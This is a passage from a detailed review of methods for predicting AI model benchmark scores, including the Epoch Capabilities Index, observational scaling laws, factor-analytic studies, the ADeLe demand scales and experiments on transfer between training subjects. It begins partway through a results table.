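| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 86% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 10 points apart on the easy benchmark and 78 points apart on the hard one, although the difference in capability is the same. The formula has no term for guessing. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so a model with very low capability would get about half right by guessing, but the formula would predict a score close to zero.

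### How well the single scale predicts

Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The table with these figures covers both the fit to all the data and a tenfold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the data at a time. They do not explain how they chose the tenths. If they hid scattered scores, this was the easiest kind of held-out test. The method also estimates 253 quantities, about one for every five scores, so some of the good fit is to be expected.

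A clearer test predicted a measure from outside the 38 benchmarks. The evaluation organisation METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures, then predicted the time horizons of the other 40% with an R² of 0.85. Using the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

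The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a negative R² as a predictor of METR's results, even though METR's tasks are also about software. In this case a general index predicted a software result much better than a software benchmark did. The comparison is not quite fair to the software category, because one benchmark is a noisier measure than an index built from dozens. It also involved few models. Six benchmarks did better than the index, including FrontierMath with an R² of 0.97, but none had more than 13 models in common with METR's data. The index had about twice as many, so even its forecasts covered only about ten hidden models.

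Some of the single scale's errors also seem to follow the developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat the pattern as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things, which fits the "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found in much the same data. A forecaster could therefore predict better by considering a model's particular strengths as well as its general score.

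Developers might also train their models for the benchmarks they publish, which would make the index a worse guide to other tests. The researchers estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and benchmarks that they do not. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress among the best models. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, with p-values averaging 0.22, so the gap is not clear evidence of such training.

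Forecasts about future models are harder. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' capabilities forward from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They chose that date as an especially difficult test because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about to appear.

Even a perfect forecast of a future model's capability would not be enough to predict its score on a new and very difficult benchmark. Suppose the best current model has a capability of 2.0 and scores 2%. This result fits a slope of 4 and a difficulty of about 3.0 just as well as a slope of 2 and a difficulty of about 3.9. A future model with a capability of 3.0 would score about 53% in the first case and 13% in the second. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks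 because few models do well on them yet.

### A scale without a natural unit

One objection to the index is that its numbers have no natural unit. The predicted scores would stay the same if someone doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, or if they added 10 to every capability and difficulty. The published index uses a different scale from the paper's. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Epoch AI says the scale is arbitrary and absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

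It is harder to establish whether equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the shape of the curve that links capability to scores, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve. Stretching the top of the scale and redrawing the curves to match would also leave every predicted score unchanged. A claim that AI progress has doubled in speed, measured in index points, therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

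Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid this problem because they are in percentages. Index points can also be interpreted in terms of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. This makes the points more concrete, but only for tasks like METR's, and the relationship could change.

Besides the general index, Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a domain before it calculates such an index. The mathematics and software indices use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index, while the cyber index includes many that the general index leaves out.

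These indices are much closer to capability categories than the original scale. They show a model's strengths, but a high mathematics index mainly summarises mathematics results already known. To test whether the category helps with forecasting, an analyst would have to remove one mathematics benchmark from both indices, recalculate them and see which better predicts the missing scores. If a domain has only two benchmarks, this would leave just one to represent the whole category.

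### Observational scaling laws

The idea of forecasting results on a difficult test from a few summary scores is older than the index. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size or the computing power used to train it. Researchers normally derive them by training many models of different sizes, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 existing public models instead.

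The analyst first uses principal component analysis to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few capability numbers. She then relates these numbers to training compute, separately for each model family. One family may need far more compute than another to reach the same capabilities, but models with the same capability numbers should do equally well on a new task, whatever their family. Finally, she fits an S-shaped curve relating the capability numbers to weaker models' scores on the new task, and extends it to predict stronger models' scores.

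Ruan and two co-authors used this method to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. They based the predictions on simpler tests that involve no such tasks. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth curve, which they could predict from small models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the capability numbers came from seven benchmarks and 77 models, and the forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based on compute or parameter count.

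These results show that scores on other tests are better predictors than model size, but the results are less informative about categories. Predictions were best with three components, which suggests that a single number misses some information. However, each component is a weighted mixture of all seven benchmarks and does not correspond to a subject such as mathematics or coding, and the first component alone covered about 80% of the variation.

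### Separating ability from model size

Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that this first component, like the general factors in other studies, largely reflects model size. He tested the idea on 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The subtasks include answering questions about penguins listed in a table, detecting sarcasm, and, in Web of Lies, working out who is telling the truth.

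For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count and allows for guessing. Size explained 52% of the variation on the subtask it predicted best, which involves humorous edits to names, but only 12% on Web of Lies. When he subtracted each model's predicted score from its actual score and correlated the differences, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore partly explains why the scores rise together, but most of the correlation remains among models of the same size.

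Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size affects five hidden capabilities and these affect the 19 scores. Each score also has its own error, which the principal components in Ruan's method do not allow for. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, whereas the largest factor in Kearns's model accounted for 41%. He concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size.

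Kearns also fitted a version that used the same rescaled scores but left out model size. Its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation, almost the same as the 41%, 36% and 14% in his preferred model. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split up mainly because he rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, not because he took account of model size.

For the held-out test, he removed each subtask in turn and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relationship between those capabilities and the missing subtask using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. This is harder than predicting a random fifth, because all the hidden scores are higher than those used for fitting. The errors below are averages over the 19 subtasks, on the rescaled scores.

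| Method | Mean squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Kearns's structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that used other test scores predicted scores better than model size did on every subtask, but it is much less certain which of the two is better. Kearns's method had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but he reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Comparing the published errors subtask by subtask, which is usually more sensitive, gives a p-value of about 0.18. Most of the gap in average error comes from one subtask about the timing of events. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99.

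Kearns also did not compare the two leading methods, which each describe a model with five numbers, against a single general score. That comparison matters most for categories. The hidden subtasks were also similar in format to the others, since all 19 are multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection. The capabilities Kearns identifies do not follow familiar labels either. One is strongest on sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes, but also contributes to logical deduction.

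### Economic benchmarks on a recent leaderboard

Zhu did compare several factors with a single index, using data from more recent models. The data come from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. After removing entries with too few results, Zhu had 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, so the same model can appear more than once. The main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

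Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid or practical work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, and two benchmarks from the τ-Bench family test whether a model can use software tools to serve customers. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, research coding, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The structural hypothesis was that, once scores were adjusted for release date, parallel analysis would keep a factor on which all four economic benchmarks loaded at least 0.40 and more strongly than on any other factor. It failed because parallel analysis kept only one factor for the whole set of benchmarks. In the unadjusted scores, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, which accounted for 79% of the variation, and the second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random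 data could produce.

Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploratory step. All four economic benchmarks now had their highest loadings on the same factor, but so did Terminal-Bench Hard (loading 0.82), which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a test of broad knowledge (0.69). Both had higher loadings than the two τ-Bench tests, so even this factor is a poor match for the economic label.

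To test prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and summarised the other 11 in several ways. Zhu then fitted a formula relating each summary to the hidden benchmark, using four-fifths of the configurations, and used it to predict the remaining fifth's scores on that benchmark. The table gives the results for the four economic benchmarks. Errors are in standard deviations, so if a benchmark's standard deviation is 15 points, an error of 0.47 is about 7 points.

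| Predictors | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| First of the three factors only | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| All three factors | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Three factors and details of the model | 0.80 | 0.44 |

A simple average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was clearly above zero overall and for three of the four benchmarks, but for τ²-Bench, one of the two customer service tests, it could be due to chance. The overall result was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each of the 89 models.

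The first factor predicted surprisingly badly by itself, given that it accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Zhu notes that the scores do not determine its direction well. Comparing the three factors with this one instead of the average would have made them look far more valuable. Readers therefore need to know how a study calculates its general score before accepting that something else improves on it.

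The gain also depends on the type of formula. The 77% and 81% figures come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Elastic net, a similar method, gave nearly the same gain. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks. The increase in squared error was about five or six times the gain under ridge regression.

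There is a reasonable case for trusting the linear methods more. They had smaller errors with both sets of predictors, and fewer than 80 training examples is too little data for trees with three inputs. But Zhu's plan did not specify which method would decide the question. The extra factors probably contain some useful information, but not much, and a forecaster could easily lose it by choosing the wrong method.

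### Why the two tests can disagree

The structural test supported one factor, while three factors did better than an average in the predictive test. These results are compatible because the tests have different standards. Here, parallel analysis would have kept a second factor only if it accounted for more than one and a half benchmarks' worth of variation, but a factor that accounts for far less can still improve a forecast.

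The invented example of two mathematics and two coding tests shows how this happens. Tests with the same label correlated at 0.8 and the others at 0.7, and parallel analysis kept only the general factor. An analyst who wants to predict the second coding test can explain 65% of its variation with the average of the other three tests, or 64% with the first coding test alone. If she uses all three but gives the first coding test extra weight, she can explain 69%. The coding category is too weak for parallel analysis to keep as a factor, yet it improves the forecast by about as much as Zhu's three factors did.

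In this example, the whole gain comes from the other coding test. If the analyst also hid that test, she would have only the mathematics tests, which explain 54%, and no combination of them would recover the difference between mathematics and coding.

When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, and when Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, Terminal-Bench Hard stayed too. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all the economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test, but did not run it. If the gain then disappeared, it would suggest that the economic benchmarks contain information about one another that the other benchmarks lack. If the gain remained, the useful information would lie in the other benchmarks, and the economic label would explain little of the gain.

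Some evidence already supports the second possibility. The three factors also improved the forecasts for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and the average gain across those eight was slightly larger than the average gain for the economic benchmarks. Because the advantage extends to nearly every test, it supports reporting more than one number about a model but doesn't justify singling out economic capability.

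### Categories and models released in the same months

A direct test of a category would check whether the average of its own benchmarks predicts better than a general average, as in the example with five models and four cyber tests. Ho and colleagues, Kearns and Zhu all tested something slightly different. Zhu describes a closer test by Wan and colleagues, who built benchmarks for particular occupations and compared how well these and ordinary capability benchmarks predicted the ranking of ten models on GDPval. The occupational benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons. This favours the category, but ten models is a very small sample, and each comparison was with a single capability benchmark, which is easier to beat than a general average.

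The evidence is even thinner for dangerous capabilities. Neither Kearns nor Zhu included a test of cyber offence or biology. Ho and colleagues included one cyber test, Cybench, among their 38 benchmarks, but most models scored too low on it to show how well the general scale predicts Cybench scores. These studies do not establish whether a general score predicts performance on cyber offence as well as it does on economic tasks.

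All of these forecasts also look more accurate because they cover models of different ages or sizes. In Zhu's data, release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden economic scores. Scores vary less among models of the same date and size, so if the forecasts are just as far off for those models, the average of the other benchmarks would explain only about 58% of the remaining variation, and the three factors about 65%. This rough calculation suggests that the headline figures are too optimistic for anyone choosing between current models.

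Zhu also removed the linear effect of release date from every benchmark. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range includes no fall, so it is unclear how much of the general factor is progress over time. Zhu recommends comparing models within one release period, since buyers choose between models from the same period.

Such comparisons are difficult with a single score. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of one another. On the invented hard benchmark, a gap of 0.2 units would separate first and tenth place by at most 20 percentage points, and neighbouring models by far less. With a typical error of 10 points, the index could not reliably predict which of two neighbouring models would do better. Knowing that one of them is unusually strong at coding could help, even if it adds little to a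 forecast across several years of models.

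## Predicting success on single tasks from their demands

A benchmark average does not show which questions a model will get wrong. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition AIME, but that figure gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much each task demands of several abilities, estimate how much of each a model has, and compare the two. If this works, a forecaster does not need to classify a task by subject, such as "mathematics" or "medicine". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature*, with a long supplement of further tests.

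### The scales and the ability profiles

The method has 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of different fields. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover other things that make a task harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. For example, ten simple additions in one question take no more mathematical skill than one, but a model that gets each right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

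Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels and gives three examples of each. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must work out where Sally will look. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are roughly tied to human ability. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who can solve the task.

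GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing about 290,000 ratings. The rated questions make up the ADeLe battery. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on joint ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with these joint ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions at each level and leave out any that demand more on another scale. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers repeated the hardest questions many times, its average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

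### One task worked through

Suppose a pharmacist wants a model to calculate a drug dose for a patient with weak kidneys, using a four-page medical record. This example uses only three of the scales.

| Scale | Task's demand | Model's ability | Difference | Chance of success on this scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Identifying relevant information | 3 | 4 | 1 | 73% |
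| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% |

The last column applies σ, the S-shaped function from the Epoch Capabilities Index, to the difference between ability and demand. The simplest formula in the supplement then takes the geometric mean of the results:

(0.38 × 0.73 × 0.88)^(1/3) ≈ 0.62

The model therefore has a predicted 62% chance of getting the dose right. Its greater weakness is applied knowledge, where one more level would raise the forecast to 74%. One more level of quantitative reasoning would raise it only to 64%.

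The full formula averages over all 18 scales and a term for guessing, so scales the task does not need can raise the forecast. If the pharmacist's task had a demand of 0 on each of the other 15 scales, and the model had an ability of 4 on each, the forecast without the guessing term would be 91%, although the task would be no easier. In tests on 15 models, probabilities from the geometric mean were off by about 21 percentage points on average, and those from a variant that gives low values less influence were off by about 11.

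For their main results, the researchers instead trained a separate predictor for each model. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees and learns from past results how much each rating matters.

### Accuracy on familiar and new tasks

The 15 models ranged from OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues compared their predictors with two kinds that use a question's text instead of its ratings. One was a random forest given the question's words as standard numerical codes (GloVe embeddings), and the other was a small Llama model trained to forecast success. The researchers hid a tenth of the questions at a time in the easiest test, and whole tasks or benchmarks in the harder ones.

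The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in brackets, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. AUROC is the chance that a question the model answered correctly had a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between forecast and actual success rates.

| Hidden questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
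|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (3) | 0.84 (4) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (2) | 0.74 (5) | 0.79 (8) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (4) | 0.48 (11) | 0.69 (12) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the trained Llama at separating successes from failures, as measured by AUROC, but their probabilities were more accurate. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training took four seconds per model instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings had a higher AUROC when the questions were new. On new benchmarks, the embeddings did no better than guessing.

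Predictions from the ratings were also less accurate on new benchmarks, mostly for reasoning models. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers blame gaps in the range of demands the 20 benchmarks cover and a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. This is a concern for anyone applying the method now, because the leading models are all reasoning models and much stronger than o1.

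The main comparison omits a simple baseline for familiar questions, the model's average score on the benchmark each question comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions on one benchmark correctly and 30% on another of the same size. A forecaster who knows only these two averages would reach an AUROC of 0.81. The 0.84 on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that demand ratings predict success better than a benchmark label does. On a new benchmark, the forecaster has no such average but could use the model's average on other benchmarks in the same category. Comparing demand ratings with that average would be the most direct test of demands against categories.

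In a related comparison in the supplement, Zhou and colleagues rated the same questions on six kinds of work, such as summarising and technical help, and on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. With the best variant of the simple formula for each, the AUROC was 0.67 for the kinds of work, 0.70 for Bloom's taxonomy and 0.76 for the 18 scales. Part of the scales' advantage may come from having three times as many ratings per question.

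Most of the accuracy comes from a few of the numbers:

| Numbers given to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On new benchmarks, adding the other 13 numbers to the best six barely improves predictions. The researchers chose those six using results from the same battery, which may slightly overstate how well they predict. Even so, a forecaster may not need to distinguish 18 abilities to predict success on unfamiliar tasks.

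### Benchmarks that demand more than they claim

Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark tests before running a model on it. A test of logical reasoning should include questions at several levels of logical reasoning and demand little else. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on nearly every other scale. The questions in three benchmarks about time, including TimeQA, cover too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish well between models.

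In a later essay, the researchers, writing as the ADeLe Team, compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to test with those the ratings indicate. The overlap was highest for the science benchmark SciBench, at 40%. Of the five abilities on its two lists combined, two appear on both. The overlap was 0% for nine benchmarks, including the law school admission test LSAT.

A benchmark with a score of 0% can still be useful for forecasting. The LSAT demands reading, reasoning and knowledge together, as does much legal work, so it could predict performance on that work well despite being a poor measure of any one ability. The ratings make Thomson's explanation of the general factor more plausible, since they suggest that many benchmarks draw on several abilities at once.

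### Better categories or better descriptions

Most pairs of scales are weakly or moderately correlated across the questions in the battery. Only two correlations are above 0.8, and both involve the scale for learning and forming abstract concepts. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the scales may correspond to distinct capabilities. But these correlations are between the demands of questions, so they show that a question can require a lot of knowledge and little arithmetic. The models that know the most could still be the best at arithmetic.

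If the same questions were hard for all models, a forecaster would need only one difficulty rating for each question and one general score for each model. The 18 scales would then be a good way to estimate difficulty, but a model's profile would add nothing to its general score. The main accuracy figures cannot rule this out because each covers only one model.

Some evidence suggests that models' profiles differ. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, whereas small DeepSeek models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model did well at logical reasoning for their size. The predictors for these DeepSeek models also relied on partly different scales from those for the OpenAI and Llama models. A better test would use questions that only one of two models answers correctly, and compare how well the models' profiles and their general scores predict which model that is.

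The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis is a poor way to find capabilities. It misses an ability that nearly all models of a generation have, or nearly all lack, because that ability does not make their scores vary. This is correct, and it matters when a forecaster wants to know whether a particular model can do a particular task. It matters much less for predicting which model will do better, since an ability they all share does not make one score higher than another.

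The team also objects that Epoch AI's index has only one dimension and that its scale shifts as new models and benchmarks arrive. A model's ADeLe ability score doesn't depend on other models' results, which makes it easier to compare models from different years. It does depend on the questions, though. Few of them test a single ability, and the team acknowledges in the supplement that the mix of demands can affect calibration. Some abilities of strong models also come out well above 5, although the battery has few questions at level 5 or above. To get these values, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give that point half the weight in fitting the curve.

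The essay concedes that the team found the initial taxonomy of scales "not that relevant" as long as researchers go on to build predictive models and select the dimensions that help. This fits better with treating the scales as useful descriptions of tasks than as the true divisions of a model's ability.

Another doubt is whether GPT-4o's ratings measure what they are meant to. The scale for recognising the limits of one's knowledge was the most useful on average, but GPT-4o may simply give high ratings on it to any question that looks hard. The scale could then partly be a measure of general difficulty. Agreement with human raters does not rule this out, since people may do the same. GPT-4o could also misjudge questions it cannot solve. Zhou and colleagues expect better raters to improve the forecasts, but a new rater could also shift the levels, making old and new profiles no longer comparable.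 The supplement considers DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model as alternative raters.

### Long tasks with tools

The battery consists mostly of exam-style questions. The researchers say few of its benchmarks require a model to interact with its surroundings or change its plans, and none of the 20 covers cyber offence. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how well demand ratings would predict whether a model can repair a large program or break into a network.

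Tasks are harder to rate when some of their demands only appear during the work. From the instruction "fix this error", a rater often cannot tell whether the repair will take one line or a new design. Tools also change the demands. A model with a calculator needs less quantitative skill, but has to use it at the right times. A rating would therefore have to cover a task together with a set of tools, and an ability profile would have to cover a model together with its harness.

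The volume scale partly covers task length, and the ADeLe Team notes that it closely resembles METR's time horizon. The team argues that a single dimension like this predicts much less than a full set. The results above support that for exam questions, where predictions from even three numbers were clearly worse than predictions from 19. Length might matter more on tasks that take hours, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

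### Choosing which questions to run

Researchers outside the original team have used the scales to estimate benchmark scores from fewer questions. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) rate every question in a benchmark on 16 of the scales, group questions with similar demands, and run a model on one question from each group. They estimate the full score partly from these answers, weighted by group size, and partly from curves that relate the model's success to the demand levels.

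*Scales++* estimated full scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, to within 3.2 percentage points on average using 0.25% of the questions. Its estimates for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions, were off by 2.9 points using 2% of the questions. Earlier methods choose questions based on which ones existing models got wrong, and one of them needs full results from 319 models. *Scales++* needs no earlier results, so it reduces the initial work by a factor of more than 18 and can be used on a brand-new benchmark.

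The error on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks. The exam has about 2,500 questions, so a 2% sample has about 50. If a model answers 10% of the exam correctly, its score on 50 random questions would differ from its full score by about 3.3 points on average. The method also predicts a benchmark score from that benchmark's own questions, which is the shortest range of prediction. The results suggest that the ratings describe questions well enough to pick a varied sample, but provide no evidence that a model's profile carries over to other tasks.

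One version of *Scales++* replaces GPT-4o as the rater with a small network trained to imitate GPT-4o's ratings. With 0.5% or 1% of the questions, it still did better than the older methods that fit a statistical model to past results. Approximate ratings therefore seem to be good enough, at least for this purpose.

### Evidence in correct answers

Demand ratings become less useful once a model succeeds at nearly everything in the battery. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way a model solves easy tasks can help predict its performance on hard ones. The researchers used past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and called a task saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict the ability of 16 newer models on the remaining, harder tasks. For each model, they used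 only transcripts of saturated tasks it had solved, so the number of right answers could not inform the prediction.

The most accurate method had a language model compare the transcripts of two models at a time. Its mean squared error was 0.26 on the ability scale, while the baseline's was 5.3 times as high, or about 1.4. Methods that scored transcripts one by one or used features such as their length had errors of 0.86 to 1.01 and were not reliably better than the baseline.

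The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better. A baseline that added half a year of typical progress would probably have been more accurate, so it is unclear how much of the fivefold improvement comes from information in the transcripts.

A second experiment is stronger evidence that the transcripts matter. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the error in cybersecurity rose from 0.20 to 0.75, and it rose by similar factors in coding and science. Hiding the models' tool use raised the error in cybersecurity to 0.79 but made no difference in coding. These are multi-step tasks of the kind the ADeLe battery mostly lacks, so transcripts may help where it is difficult to rate the task alone. However, developers of closed models often do not release the full reasoning,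 which would make the method less accurate for outside evaluators.

The forecasts were also unstable over time. In mathematics and science, the comparison method failed to beat even this baseline in four of ten tests on different half-years, including mathematics in early 2026. When it used models from late 2024 as the reference, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

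## Experiments that change one ability and measure the others

Correlated scores cannot show whether making a model better at mathematics would also make it better at coding, because developers may have worked on both. Researchers can find out by changing one ability and testing the others. Some train a model further in one subject, some leave a subject out of the training data, and some switch off small parts of a finished model.

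### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a developer trains a model on algebra alone, and its score on a new algebra test rises by ten points. The gains on other tests should depend on what lies behind the scores, as in these invented figures:

| If scores depend on | Geometry | Coding | Unit conversion in chemistry | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A separate ability for each category | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
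| Many unrelated skills | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

A category behaves as a unit if changing performance on some of its tasks also changes performance on the rest, and by more than on tasks outside the category. The first row is what Epoch AI's "deep" explanation predicts, while under its "contingent" explanation most gains would be on tasks similar to those trained on. In the last row, chemistry gains most because converting units involves rearranging equations, which geometry problems require less often.

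However, broad gains can occur without a general ability. In Thomson's model, each test draws on 60 of 100 unrelated skills. A developer who raised all 60 skills behind one test by one point each would raise that test's score by 60 points and a typical other test's score by 36. Narrow tasks are more informative because two tasks that each need ten random skills share only one on average, so training on one should hardly affect the other unless the AI model has a general ability.

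Scores can also change for reasons mostly unrelated to the ability being tested. A model may know an answer but write it in a format the scoring program can't read, and training on almost any subject could correct that. Damaging a model's ability to read would lower nearly every score without showing that the tests measure the same thing.

### Training in one subject

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems, and compared two methods using the same problems. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked solutions, which here came from a larger model. The table gives percentage scores on ten of their twelve tests.

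| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
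| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised all twelve scores. The average gain was 26 points on the four mathematics tests, about 10 on the science, coding and medicine tests, and about 4 on the tests that need little reasoning, excluding CoQA. The training seems to have produced both a general improvement and a more specific one. The planning result is harder to interpret because the score rose from 11% to between 65% and 69% whichever way the researchers trained the model, so the untrained model was probably giving many answers in the wrong format.

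Training on the same mathematics problems raised the coding score by 11 points with reinforcement learning but lowered it by 8 with imitation. How training in mathematics affects coding therefore depends on the training method as well as on the two subjects. Imitation also affected the mathematics tests differently, raising the AIME score by 39 points and lowering the OlympiadBench score by 3.

Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found that gains in mathematics generally carried over better to other tests in models trained by reinforcement learning. They measured this with a transferability index, the average relative gain on another group of tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index is fragile because a single test can reverse its sign. One version of their own model, trained to imitate shorter solutions, has an index of +742 for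 other reasoning tests, but it would be about −25 without the planning test.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained four copies by reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 problems from one subject, and tested every copy on all four subjects. The gains are in percentage points.

| Training subject | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
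|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training did little for logic. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in its original training, and that practice in any subject helped it use what it had learned.

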